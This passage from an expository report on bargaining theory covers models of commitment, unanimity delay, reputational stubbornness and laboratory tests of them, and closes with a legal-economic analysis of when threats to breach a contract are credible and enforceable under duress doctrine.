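The result also depends on the parties having some room to concede, however little. If incompatible demands always ended the round, every efficient split would be an equilibrium, and so would endless disagreement. Endless disagreement would even be renegotiation-proof in the formal sense, since the strategies never lead to anything better that the parties could switch to. With finite concession costs, a party facing endless disagreement could make a small demand and force the other to accept it.

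### How long a commitment lasts

In the alternating-offers game of Miettinen and Perea, the parties avoid deadlock because they know whose turn it is to propose and no commitment lasts beyond the round. Only the responder has a reason to commit, so the parties never commit to incompatible demands. The proof assumes that committing to one more unit of the surplus costs less than 1 − δ. Miettinen and Perea note that commitments binding in future rounds would lead to inefficiency.

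Ellingsen and Miettinen analysed such durable commitments in 2014 by extending their one-round game to an infinite horizon. A negotiator's commitment to an offer lasts until it lapses at random, and a negotiator without a commitment can make a new one. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, strategies depend only on features of the past that still affect the future, such as who is currently committed. The game has a single Markov perfect equilibrium outcome, a war of attrition in which both negotiators first commit to incompatible offers and then agree once one of the commitments lapses.

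Suppose each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing in any month. The chance that at least one lapses in a given month is then 19%, so the parties wait a little over five months on average, and with a monthly discount factor of δ = 0.9 they lose about 37% of the surplus. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the terms become more equal when commitments lapse faster. A negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can commit again and wait for the other's to lapse, and can hold out for a better offer when that is likely to happen sooner. More patient and less risk-averse negotiators also get a larger expected share.

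Dutta attributes the difference from the infinite-horizon concession model to this reliance on chance. When backing down is a choice, a generous offer makes it easier for the other side to back down, so both parties have a reason to demand less.

### Why unanimity makes delay worse

The problem grows when several parties must all agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) considers three or more parties dividing one surplus. At the start of each round, every party tries to commit to a minimum share. Each attempt succeeds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and any resulting commitment lapses at the end of the round. A party whose attempt fails will accept anything at least as good as waiting. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. Miettinen and Vanberg look for stationary equilibria, in which parties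 do not change their behaviour from one round to the next.

Suppose three parties divide $100 under a unanimity rule, δ is 0.9, and each commits to $33.33. They agree at once. Waiting a round would be worth $30 to each, so if one party's commitment fails, the proposer can offer it $30 and keep the extra $3.33. Another party might therefore raise its own demand to $36.67, hoping to capture that amount. If its commitment holds, two things can happen that change its payoff:

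- Both other commitments hold, with probability ρ². There is no deal, and it loses $3.33 by having to wait.
- At least one of the others fails and someone else made the raised demand's counterpart offer, that is, the party was not chosen to propose. This has probability ⅔(1 − ρ²), and it gains $3.33.

The higher demand gives a better average result if ρ² is below 2/5, or ρ below about 63%. The size of the prize cancels out, so patience makes no difference. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that when ρ is below this threshold, every stationary equilibrium involves some delay. The general threshold for n parties is ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). It is about 82% for five parties, 92% for ten and 97% for 27, the number of states in the European Union. With more parties, somebody's commitment is more likely to fail, so it is more tempting to hold out for the resulting gain.

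Reliable commitments do not guarantee agreement either. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands everything except what the others would get by waiting. With three parties, they then reach a deal only if at least two of the three commitments fail. At ρ = 0.5, this happens in half of all rounds, and the parties keep about 91% of the surplus when δ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, it happens in only 2.8% of rounds, and they keep about 22%. No party can gain by demanding less, because to make its demand compatible with a second party's commitment, it would have to ask for only what it could get by waiting, and so would gain nothing from a deal.

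Miettinen and Vanberg find that the parties always agree at once under any rule that requires less than unanimity, even if it allows only one dissenter. A proposer leaves out whoever demands the most, so the parties undercut one another until no commitment exceeds the value of waiting. The deal can be very unequal. With three parties, majority rule and δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps $70, one responder gets $30 and the other gets nothing. The model also assumes that delay is the only possible problem. In practice, a majority can adopt a policy that harms the members it outvotes, which a unanimity rule prevents.

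If commitments fail at a steady rate over time, fewer fail between rounds when rounds are held more often. An efficient equilibrium then exists, but so does the equilibrium with maximal demands. Payoffs in the maximal-demands equilibrium fall towards zero because two commitments almost never fail in the same round. A milder equilibrium also exists, in which agreement needs only one commitment to fail. If each of three commitments fails once a year on average and the discount rate is 3% a year, the parties lose only about 1% of the surplus in this equilibrium. These results assume that parties can renew their commitments before every round, however close together the rounds are.

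### Offers that can be withdrawn after acceptance

So far, this report has assumed that an accepted offer is final. *Bargaining Without Commitment* (Muthoo 1989, published as a journal article in 1990) relaxes that assumption by letting parties retract offers that the other side has accepted. *Equilibrium Bounded Bargaining* (Vartiainen 2003) points out that some commitment remains in Muthoo's approach, because an accepted offer takes effect unless the party that made it retracts it.

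The right to retract an offer matters most when acceptance reveals information about the buyer. A customer who agrees to $130 has shown that the batch is worth at least that much to them, and the supplier may wish it had asked for more. Muthoo (1994) studied a seller who does not know the buyer's valuation and can withdraw an offer immediately after the buyer accepts it.

The benchmark is the Coase conjecture, which concerns a seller who cannot commit to a price and can keep making new offers. Because the buyer expects the price to fall, the seller almost immediately charges the lowest amount the batch might be worth to the buyer. Suppose the batch costs $60 to make and is equally likely to be worth $100 or $160 to the buyer. A seller who could commit to one price would charge $160, sell half the time, and earn $50 on average. Under the Coase conjecture, the seller charges $100 and earns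 $40.

Muthoo finds that if the seller can withdraw an accepted offer, any seller payoff from zero up to the fixed-price profit is possible in equilibrium, which here means anything from $0 to $50. The ability to withdraw therefore does not reliably help the seller. The Coase conjecture no longer predicts the outcome, which depends instead on what the parties expect of each other.

Vartiainen removes the remaining commitment. Trade counts as agreed only if, from some point on, the seller keeps offering the same price and the buyer keeps accepting it. This game also has many equilibria, which Vartiainen narrows down by letting the seller switch to a more profitable one whenever the switch would itself be stable. The seller still gets only the low price of $100 in the example, unless it is common knowledge that the batch is worth more to the buyer. The freedom to change its mind weakens the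 seller because it cannot promise to hold out for a better price.

### When there is a new surplus every period

In all of these models, bargaining ends once the parties have a deal. But a supplier and customer who trade every month have to consider how this month's price will affect next month's. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, analyses the case where each agreement sets a precedent.

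Two equally patient parties divide a new surplus of 1 each period, and it perishes if they do not use it. Each party either stays flexible or pays a small cost c to commit to a share between one half and the whole. The outcome depends on both choices:

| Choices | Division this period | Status quo next period |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | Same as the status quo | Unchanged |
| One committed, one flexible | Committed party gets its demand, the other gets the rest | This division |
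| Both committed to one half | Half each | Half each |
| Both committed, demands clash | Nothing for either | Unchanged |

The status quo is therefore the last division the parties reached. If the customer gives in to a price of $160 in June, which leaves it none of the surplus, $160 is also the default price in July.

Pei assumes that each extra unit of surplus is worth less to a party than the one before. Efficiency here means the largest possible sum of the two parties' payoffs, which requires an even split. This is stricter than Pareto efficiency. If a share s is worth √s, for example, an even split gives each party about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving everything to one party yields a total of 1.

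As a benchmark, Pei considers a status quo that changes for reasons outside the parties' control. In every Markov perfect equilibrium of that game, a party that commits at all commits to the whole surplus. A party has no reason to commit to its status quo share or less, because staying flexible avoids the cost of commitment. Moderate demands above that share are worse than sometimes demanding everything and otherwise staying flexible. For example, with the square-root payoffs and an even status quo, successfully committing to 64% is worth 0.8. Demanding everything 80% of the time and staying flexible the other 20% is worth about 0.94 against a flexible opponent, causes fewer clashes with a committed one, and lowers the average cost of commitment. In the benchmark, the two parties' payoffs never add up to more than 1.

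Pei proves that much better equilibria exist when the parties' own agreements determine the status quo. If the parties are patient enough and lose little enough by committing, they can commit to half each in almost all periods, and their payoffs come close to the efficient level. This is possible from any initial status quo that gives both of them something.

Precedent makes it dangerous to be flexible, because a party that once obtains the whole surplus can expect to keep nearly all of it in future. A flexible party that meets a demand for everything loses this period's share and almost all of its future share. If it has committed to half, the demands clash and both parties lose one period's surplus, but the even status quo survives. Giving up c to commit to half therefore protects a party against a bad precedent. Precedent also increases the gain from a successful demand for everything,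 but when the other party has almost always committed to half, such a demand will usually just cause a clash.

As in the one-round game, neither party can always commit to half, because the other would then stay flexible to avoid c, which would invite a demand for everything. Both parties therefore randomise in Pei's equilibrium. With square-root payoffs, δ = 0.99, c = 0.01 and an even status quo, Pei's equations imply that each party commits to half 97.6% of the time, stays flexible 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 6,900 periods. That small risk of facing a demand for everything is enough to make committing to half worthwhile. Each party's average payoff is about 0.697, compared with 0.707 from an even split, and most of the difference is the c lost by committing. The even split eventually ends when a demand for everything meets a flexible opponent. In this example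 that happens about once in 146,000 periods, too rarely to matter much to parties who discount the future at 1% a period.

The parties could also deter greedy demands by threatening to fight over every later surplus if one of them takes everything. Pei's equilibria don't rely on this threat, because both parties would want to call off the fight. In these equilibria, the wasted surplus becomes negligible at every status quo, even those the parties would never expect to reach, as the parties grow more patient and the cost of commitment falls.

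Pei's theorem shows that these equilibria exist but does not rule out others. The equations that determine behaviour at an even status quo have a second solution, in which the parties' payoffs are close to zero and, in the example above, each party demands everything nearly 99% of the time. Pei selects the high-payoff solution. Precedent gives patient parties a reason to make fair demands if they already expect fair demands from each other, but the theorem does not explain how that expectation would arise.

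## Do people use commitment power as the models predict?

Most bargaining models assume that each party cares only about its own payoff and correctly anticipates what the other will do. Either assumption may fail for real negotiators. Outsiders can rarely see how much a negotiator would lose by backing down, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets that loss, decides who may commit, and observes what people do with real money at stake.

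The usual starting point is the ultimatum game, in which the proposer makes a single offer and, in theory, gets the whole surplus. Chlaß and Miettinen note that proposers actually offer 40% to 50% on average, and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. They also cite an early experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which one side sent a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. The side that sent the delegate did better, whether it made the offer or responded to it.

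### Demands that bind completely

Chlaß and Miettinen asked 288 students in Jena to divide €12 in pairs. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so an agreement created a surplus of €10. A third of the students played the plain ultimatum game. In another third, the responder first announced a minimum share and could not lower it. The proposer saw this minimum before making an offer. In the remaining third, both sides announced minimum shares at the same time. Everyone kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner each round.

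If only the responder can commit, a selfish responder should demand €10, which leaves the proposer the €2 it could get without a deal. The prediction is the same when both can commit, as long as proposers avoid commitments that can hurt them and never help. For example, if the responder has committed to €7, a proposer that commits to €6 gets only €2, while a flexible proposer could offer the €7 and keep €5. Without this condition, many other splits are possible equilibria, including an even one.

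| Who could commit | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | What experienced players did | Agreement in late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €12, €0 | About 80% of proposers tried to keep more than €6 | Roughly three quarters |
| Responder only | €2, €10 | About 80% of responders committed to €5 or €6 | 21.2 points higher |
| Both | €2, €10 | Almost everyone in both roles committed to €5 or €6 | 25.7 points higher |

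No responder committed to €10. The most common commitment was €6, an even split of the whole sum. An ultimatum proposer and a responder who alone can commit have almost mirror-image incentives, so the theory predicts they will be equally greedy, but the responders asked for much less.

Standard theory also predicts agreement in all three treatments, so the ability to commit should not make agreement more likely. In the experiment, however, students who could commit agreed far more often. Chlaß and Miettinen report in the published version that efficiency in late rounds was almost 100% with commitments, which implies roughly three quarters for the ultimatum game. The chance of agreement rose by about 1.3 percentage points a round when the responder could commit and 2.1 points when both players could, but it did not rise with practice in the ultimatum game.

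By the last round, responders with commitment power earned about €2.30 to €2.40 more than ultimatum responders, while proposers earned about the same as ultimatum proposers. The responders' gain therefore came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. Responders and proposers earned about the same when only the responder could commit, and proposers earned €0.35 more on average when both could, although the theory predicts that responders would earn more than proposers.

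A likely reason for the extra agreements is that an ultimatum proposer has to guess the least that the responder will accept, and sometimes guesses too low. If the responder first announces a minimum of €6, the proposer no longer has to guess. When both sides commit at once, each has to guess the other's demand, but an even split is focal, meaning that it stands out as what each expects the other to choose. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts that when committing costs little, the two sides will almost always commit to incompatible demands. In Jena, where commitments were free, experienced players almost never did. They settled on an even split, which is an equilibrium when commitments are free, though a fragile one.

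### Why responders asked for so little

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. A preference for equal payoffs would explain why people favored €6, but not why responders with commitment power were less greedy than ultimatum proposers. Random mistakes don't explain the results either. If people sometimes make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, a proposer can't be sure what the responder will demand, and so should commit to less than responders do. Instead, both sides committed to half.

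Reciprocity does better. In Chlaß and Miettinen's version, the weight a person puts on the other's payoff, relative to their own, depends on the most they can still get after the other's move. If that is more than €6, the weight is θ. If it is less, the weight is −θ, meaning they resent the other's payoff. If it is exactly €6, they care only about their own money.

Suppose a responder commits to an amount c above €6. Agreeing is then worth 12 − c − θc to the proposer, and an impasse is worth 2. The proposer prefers an impasse if c is above 10/(1 + θ). With θ = 2/3 this limit is €6, so even a commitment to €7 would lead to an impasse. In the ultimatum game, a responder with the same θ accepts any offer of at least 10θ/(1 + θ), which is €4, so the proposer can keep €8.

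The difference comes from the €2 that the proposer gets if the two sides fail to agree. Rejecting an even split would cost the proposer €4 and the responder €6, so punishing is cheaper for the proposer. If an impasse left both with nothing, under the same equations either side could claim up to €7.20. Chlaß and Miettinen used the same impasse payoffs in every treatment, so their experiment cannot test whether the €2 matters this much.

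They also find evidence that people care about equal opportunity, meaning that they dislike having fewer meaningful choices than their opponent. An ultimatum proposer can choose among a dozen payoffs, while the responder can only accept or reject. If both commit to €6, each has two choices left. In a test of moral reasoning after the experiment, ultimatum responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights had insisted on higher offers. This correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it.

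### Choosing how firmly to commit

Unlike the students in Jena, who could not choose a weak commitment, responders in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) chose both a minimum acceptable offer and the cost of backing down from it. The proposer saw both numbers before making an offer, and responders paid the cost only if they accepted less than their stated minimum.

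Suppose the surplus is $100 and the responder announces a minimum of $60. If backing down would cost it $25, its commitment is only partial, and the proposer needs to offer a selfish responder only slightly more than $25. If backing down would cost $60 or more, the commitment is fully credible.

Fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible. Those who did got better offers, because proposers were more likely to give in to them. The rest passed up this advantage, although models with known concession costs predict that they would take it. Women and people averse to inequality were especially likely to choose partial commitments.

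Responders might commit only partially to keep a deal possible in case the proposer also has a firm minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the proposer's minimum acceptable share, and the results suggest that this was not the responders' motive. In Jena, by contrast, responders became more cautious when proposers could commit too. By the last round, they asked for about €0.34 less than responders did when only they could commit.

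### Commitment by bluff

A party may be able to hold out without any binding device if the other side suspects that it will never give in. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this idea in 2000. Each party is either ordinary or, with some small probability, a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Only the party itself knows its type. If ordinary parties always compromised, anyone who held out would have to be stubborn, and an ordinary opponent would give in at once. Ordinary parties would then gain by holding out too, so they imitate the stubborn type. When two of them make incompatible demands, they fight a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to concede.

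Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, summarise the equilibrium. At most one party has a positive probability of conceding at the start. After that, both concede at constant rates. A party's reputation, the probability the other side assigns to its being stubborn, grows exponentially at that party's concession rate. Both reputations reach 1 at the same moment, and by then any party that isn't stubborn has conceded.

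Let the parties demand shares a₁ and a₂, which add up to more than 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be their discount rates. A monthly discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate r of about 0.105. If party 2 concedes, it gets 1 − a₁. Waiting a little longer costs it r₂(1 − a₁) per unit of time, but it gains a₁ + a₂ − 1 if party 1 concedes first. Party 2 is willing to do either only if the expected cost and gain are equal, so party 1 must concede at the rate

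λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The formula for λ₂ is the same with the roles exchanged. A reputation that starts at z takes ln(1/z)/λ to reach 1.

Suppose the supplier and customer each demand $70 of the $100, δ is 0.9 a month, and each is stubborn with probability 10%. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.105 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.079, or about 8% a month, and the dispute can last 29 months before only stubborn parties remain. An ordinary party's expected payoff is $30, the same as it would get by conceding on the first day.

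A bargainer can gain by demanding less. Suppose the supplier demands $60, and a supplier who does so is also stubborn with probability 10%. The growth rate of the supplier's reputation then rises to 0.14, while the customer's is 0.105. For both reputations to reach 1 at the same time, the customer has to concede at the start with probability 44%. The supplier then expects about $43 and an ordinary customer $40, so both do better than when each demands $70.

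The rarer stubborn types are, the more likely the party with the slower-growing reputation is to give in immediately. In the example with demands of $60 and $70, the customer concedes at the start 90% of the time if only one party in 10,000 is stubborn. As the share of stubborn types approaches zero, outcomes are typically efficient. If each party can also choose among many demands, the split depends only on the parties' patience, as in Rubinstein's game.

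This efficiency can disappear when the parties have other secrets. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who does not know whether the seller's production cost is high or low. The buyer may name a price between the two costs to find out which one the seller has. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so it can credibly hold out for the whole surplus, and a long delay follows. They show that this happens if the gap between the costs is large enough and a low cost is sufficiently likely.

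Letting the parties force a decision does not always shorten the dispute. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, each party can threaten to take the case to a court that can determine whether that party's demand is justified. If both sides get frequent opportunities to do this, there are equilibria in which their reputations never build up and delay remains inefficient even when stubborn types are extremely rare.

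### Imitating stubborn robots

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by introducing stubborn players, whose demands were fixed. Each side made an opening demand, and if the demands clashed, both sides repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Participants imitated the stubborn players, as the model predicts.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, used a richer game of alternating offers, in which people could change their demands. Their four main treatments involved 272 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. The sum to be divided shrank by 10% after each round, so two ordinary players should agree at once, with the proposer taking about 53%. In half of the treatments, each participant had a 25% chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%, and everyone knew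 this. Either party could also walk away in half of the treatments, and doing so gave each of them a third of the remaining sum.

The option to walk away should stop players from bluffing by imitating a robot. An ordinary player gets 30% by giving in to a robot but a third by leaving, so they would leave. The imitator would then also get only a third. The table shows how often people opened by demanding more than two thirds, after three practice games.

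| | No way to walk away | Could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Robots present | About 45% | 13% |
| No robots | 11% | 10% |

As predicted, many people imitated the robots, and most stopped when their opponents could leave. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10% to 13% of participants were stubborn themselves, because they made demands that could not benefit them and kept making them in later games. In the treatment with robots and no option to leave, about another third were bluffing.

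Without robots, there was little sign of bluffing, even though some of the humans were stubborn. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people lacked a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, which the robots provided. Abreu and Gul's model assumes this shared belief, so it is harder to apply to negotiations where nobody knows what kinds of stubbornness to expect.

The option to leave reduced delay but did not raise efficiency. In matches between two humans, the responder left immediately 18% of the time with robots in the pool and 16% without. Most of these exits followed greedy demands, but some people left even though the offer was worth more than a third of the money. Every exit wasted a third of it, which offset the gain from quicker agreements. Heggedal and colleagues attribute the excess exits largely to a dislike of unfair offers.

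### When the stubborn type wants a fair split

Stubbornness has a different effect if the people who never give in are the ones who insist on equal payoffs. In *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2017), a draft of a 2022 article, Fanning and Kloosterman studied this case with 236 students and no robots. One player made all the offers for dividing 100 chips, with no limit on the number of rounds, and the chips lost 5% of their value after each rejection.

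The reasoning follows the Coase conjecture, with a concern for fairness in place of a low valuation. A proposer whose low offer fails will suspect that the responder cares about fairness, and will offer more next time. Responders who care only about money can foresee this and reject low offers too. If delay reduces payoffs only slightly, the proposer should therefore offer nearly equal payoffs from the start, even if few responders really insist on them.

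Fanning and Kloosterman compared this game with an ultimatum game, in one version with chips worth the same to both players and in another with chips worth three times as much to the proposer. In the unequal version, the responder needs 75 chips for equal payoffs. These are the averages for the last five of ten matches:

| Game | Smallest offer the responder would accept at first | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
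| Equal chip values, ultimatum | 27.8 chips | 82% |
| Equal chip values, repeated offers | 46.2 chips | 92% |
| Unequal chip values, ultimatum | 36.1 chips | 80% |
| Unequal chip values, repeated offers | 71.6 chips | 95% |

With repeated offers, more than nine in ten agreements were within five chips of equal payoffs. When chips had unequal values, responders earned 52% more than in the ultimatum game and proposers 28% less. The evidence for higher efficiency is weaker, because most comparisons of session averages show a significant difference but most tests on individual matches do not.

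After a rejection, proposers usually raised their offer by more than 5%, while most responders kept the same minimum. Responders could therefore hold out for a fair split without a formal commitment, and most pairs still agreed in the first round. A proposer can meet a responder's demand for half and still keep half, but two players who both imitate a robot's demand for 70% cannot agree until one gives in.

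## When is a threat to break a signed agreement credible?

After signing an agreement, one party can threaten to breach it unless the other accepts new terms. For example, a supplier might refuse to deliver parts unless the customer pays more than the agreed price, when it is too late for the customer to buy elsewhere. The customer may agree, take the parts, and then ask a court to restore the old price. Lawyers have long disagreed about what the court should do, and much of the disagreement is about whether the supplier would have carried out its threat.

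### The credibility condition

*The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) models this kind of dispute. A buyer and a seller sign a contract at price p for something worth v to the buyer. They expect it to cost the seller c, but the cost then rises to C. They can negotiate a new price before the seller decides whether to deliver, and either side can sue afterwards. The model assumes that v is greater than C, so delivery still creates a surplus.

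At the original price, a seller that delivers loses C − p. A seller that breaches bears a breach cost, D_S. The threat to breach is therefore credible if

C − p > D_S

Let D_B be what the buyer would recover after a breach. The seller will accept any price above C − D_S, and the buyer will pay any price below v − D_B. Some price suits both if

v − C > D_B − D_S

Suppose the supplier and customer have signed at $100 for a batch worth $160 to the customer, and a jump in metal prices raises the production cost from $60 to $130. If the supplier breaches, it has to pay the customer $20. Delivering at $100 would lose it $30, so it would rather breach. At a price of $110, it would lose $20 either way. The customer would get $20 from a breach, so it prefers delivery at any price below $140. The two can therefore agree on a new price between $110 and $140. If a court will not enforce that price, the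 supplier breaches and the $30 surplus from delivery is lost.

If breach cost the supplier $60, its threat would not be credible. It would lose only $30 by delivering at $100, so it would deliver, and a customer who knew this would refuse to pay more.

The first condition does not depend on how much a breach would harm the customer. A customer whose whole assembly line depends on the batch would pay more if the threat were credible, but its need for the batch gives the supplier no reason to prefer breach if the customer refuses.

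Courts normally try to award expectation damages, which would leave the buyer as well off as delivery would have. Here that amount is $60. If the supplier had to pay all of it, its threat would be credible only if its cost rose above $160, when delivery would cost more than it is worth to the buyer. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give several reasons why the seller's actual burden is often lower. Lawsuits take years, buyers settle for less to avoid a trial, and courts leave out losses that are speculative or that the seller could not have foreseen. The seller may also be unable to pay the full award. Suppose a court is equally likely to award $500 or $1,500 for a loss of $1,000. The average award equals the loss, but a seller with only $1,100 would pay $800 on average.

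The amounts D_S and D_B can differ. If each side spends $5 on lawyers after a breach, the breach costs the supplier $25 and brings the customer $15. The threat is still credible, and the joint gain from a new price rises from $30 to $40 because agreeing also saves the legal fees.

### Where the new price ends up

The two conditions leave a wide range of prices open. With breach as the disagreement outcome, the Nash bargaining solution would give $125, halfway between $110 and $140. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, argues that this is the wrong method when carrying out a threat would end the negotiation. Breach is then an outside option, which affects the terms only if the party that holds it would do better by taking it than by accepting the deal the two would otherwise reach. In that case, that party gets exactly what the option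 is worth.

Wickelgren gives the example of a miner who has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the farmer released the miner from the promise for a payment between those amounts. The Nash solution splits the gain equally, which sets the payment at $19,000. But once the miner has restored the soil, the farmer can no longer sell the release, so the threat to insist on the work is not credible if the miner offers $8,000. Wickelgren cites experiments at the London School of Economics in which this principle predicted outcomes much better than an equal split did.

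By the same reasoning, if a breach would end the parts order for good, the customer can offer $110, or a penny more, and the supplier has no reason to walk away. The supplier is in a stronger position if it can withhold deliveries while the talks continue. Each month without parts then costs the customer money, which makes a price nearer the middle of the range more likely.

### Why the customer may want a court to enforce the new price

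After delivery, the customer would like to pay only $100. But if the law allowed this, the supplier would expect it and breach instead of negotiating. The customer would then get $20 in damages, when it could have had up to $50 by paying a higher price. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that enforcing a change made under a credible threat benefits the threatened party as well as the one that made the threat. Their argument resembles Schelling's point about the "right" to be sued, because a customer that cannot bind itself to pay more cannot buy the delivery it wants.

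Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that if both parties know all the costs, courts can simply enforce every change to the agreement. The customer rejects empty threats on its own, so any change it accepts must have followed a credible threat.

A court could enforce the renegotiated price only up to a cap. Any cap above $110 would avoid a breach, provided the court could work out that minimum. The customer could also act first by promising to pay $110 when it sees that costs have risen. The supplier could then no longer credibly threaten to breach unless it gets $140. This works only if the court will enforce a promise that the supplier never asked for.

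Enforcing such changes weakens fixed prices. A customer that signs at $100 may think the supplier has taken on the whole risk of higher metal prices. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that low damages had already undermined this protection. In the example, a breach reduces the customer's expected gain by $40, while a new price reduces it by between $10 and $40. Customers may also invest less when they expect such demands, but that is a separate question.

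### When the customer cannot see the supplier's costs

A supplier can claim that its costs have risen when they have not. Let π be the customer's estimate of the probability that the cost has risen to $130. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar simplify by giving the customer all the bargaining power, so the customer either offers the lowest price that would prevent a breach or keeps the price at $100.

Suppose that courts enforce every change. If the customer offers $110, every supplier accepts and the customer gets $50. If it stays at $100, it gets $60 when the cost has not risen and $20 when it has. Offering more is better when 50 > 60(1 − π) + 20π, or π > 25%. In general, the customer offers more if

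π > (C − p − D_S)/(v − p − D_B)

The table compares three rules for the courts.

| When courts enforce the new price | Customer's average gain if π = 20% | Customer's average gain if π = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $52 | $44 |
| Always | $52 | $50 |
| Only if the threat was credible | $58 | $56 |

If courts enforce every change and π is 20%, the customer refuses to pay the higher price and loses one delivery in five. If π is 40%, it pays every supplier $110, including the 60% that would have delivered for $100. If courts check whether the threat was credible, the customer can agree to the higher price and sue to get its money back if the supplier's cost had not risen. Suppliers whose costs have not risen then have no reason to ask for more.

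Courts sometimes get the facts wrong. Suppose a court fails to recognise a real cost increase 20% of the time but never accepts a false claim of one. The supplier then needs a larger price increase to make up for the risk of losing in court, and the customer can afford to promise one because it may never have to pay. Both the smallest and largest acceptable price increases grow by a quarter, from $10 and $40 to $12.50 and $50, and the parties make just as many deals as before.

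Courts do more damage when they make the opposite mistake and believe false claims. If this sometimes happens, suppliers whose costs have not risen will claim that they have, and the customer may again refuse to pay more and risk a breach. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar find that the customer still does better than if courts enforced every change to the contract or none, because a court that checks claims will catch some of the false ones.

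The customer may also be the only one who knows whether a court would make the supplier pay $20 or $60 for breach. The customer might then exaggerate its losses to make the supplier think that breach is too expensive. But if courts enforce only changes that followed a credible threat, a customer with the $60 claim can accept the new price and later have the old one restored. The supplier can therefore ask every customer for the same increase, and it keeps the increase only if it would otherwise have breached.

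### The rule of duress

Courts usually look at the threatened party instead. Under the doctrine of duress, a party can escape a contract change it accepted because of a wrongful threat if it had no reasonable alternative. Judges consider whether the party could have bought elsewhere and whether damages would have made up for its loss.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar object that a customer with a good alternative would have refused the demand. Almost anyone who gives in can therefore meet the test for duress, so the rule has much the same effect as never enforcing a change. The rule is meant to protect vulnerable customers, but they would lose most from the breach that follows.

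Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's main example is *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), about a three-year contract for brake parts. The seller was losing money and threatened to close unless the buyer paid 30% more. The buyer agreed, and agreed to another 30% increase a month later, but eventually refused to pay more than the original price. They say the court sided with the buyer because a shortage of parts could have stopped carmakers' production lines, and that it never considered whether the seller would have closed. The evidence suggests the seller would have, since its board had already decided to shut down and it did so when the contract ended.

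A court can still be right to refuse to enforce a change to a contract. In *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902), sailors stopped work until their employer promised higher wages. On the usual account, they would have gone back to work without the raise, so the employer lost nothing when the court cancelled it.

Some courts come closer to testing credibility by asking whether circumstances changed unexpectedly. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, a market shift that turns a contract into a loss can be a good-faith reason to seek new terms. But a loss alone does not make a threat credible. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a court enforced a higher payment to a contractor whose costs had risen unexpectedly. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that the contractor might have finished the job at a loss to keep a good relationship with the city.

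### Threats that a party contrives

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) argues that credibility is the wrong test. Elhauge calls a threat contrived if the party would not have taken the threatened action if it could not have made the threat. Otherwise, the threat is an uncontrived warning. A supplier that would lose $30 by delivering and $20 by breaching would breach even if it could not communicate with the customer, so its threat is a warning. Blocking the warning would only deprive both sides of a chance to find a better outcome.

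A contrived threat can be credible because making it changes what the party will do next. Suppose the batch still costs $60, so the supplier would earn $40 by delivering at $100. It publicly vows not to deliver for less than $130. If backing down would cost it more than $60 in lost reputation, it prefers to breach and pay $20. The vow is a demand commitment, and its concession cost makes the threat of breach credible, although the supplier had no reason to breach before the vow. Anger at being refused can have a similar effect.

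A supplier can also make a contrived threat credible by withholding goods a day at a time, because each day's delay adds little to what it will owe and it can expect the customer to give in before long. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar list this among the factors that make a threat credible, and they consider a credible threat sufficient for enforcing the new price. Elhauge would refuse to enforce the new price, because the supplier would have delivered on time if it had nothing to gain from holding out.

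Elhauge gives several reasons for deterring contrived threats. If a change to the contract would make the parties better off in total, one can offer the other a bonus for agreeing to it, so no threat is needed. If the change would make them worse off in total, they will expect such threats when they sign and rely less on the contract. Some threats will fail and lead to a breach that neither side wanted. Even a bluff that the other party sees through wastes time and may provoke threats in return.

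The credibility test can also be circular. A supplier may carry out its threat to gain a reputation for toughness, but that reputation is worth having only if courts will enforce the deals it produces, so whether the threat is credible may depend on whether courts enforce them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue for enforcement on the grounds that the customer would otherwise suffer a breach. But where the supplier withholds profitable deliveries only to get a better price, refusing enforcement is more likely to end the withholding, so Elhauge's test fits their reasoning better than a simple credibility test.

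The two tests agree when the cost increase is genuine, like the one to $130. Both require a judge to decide what a party would have done in circumstances that never arose. Elhauge suggests that if a party had no reason to breach except the hope of a better deal, this is strong evidence that its threat was contrived.

### Raising one's own costs

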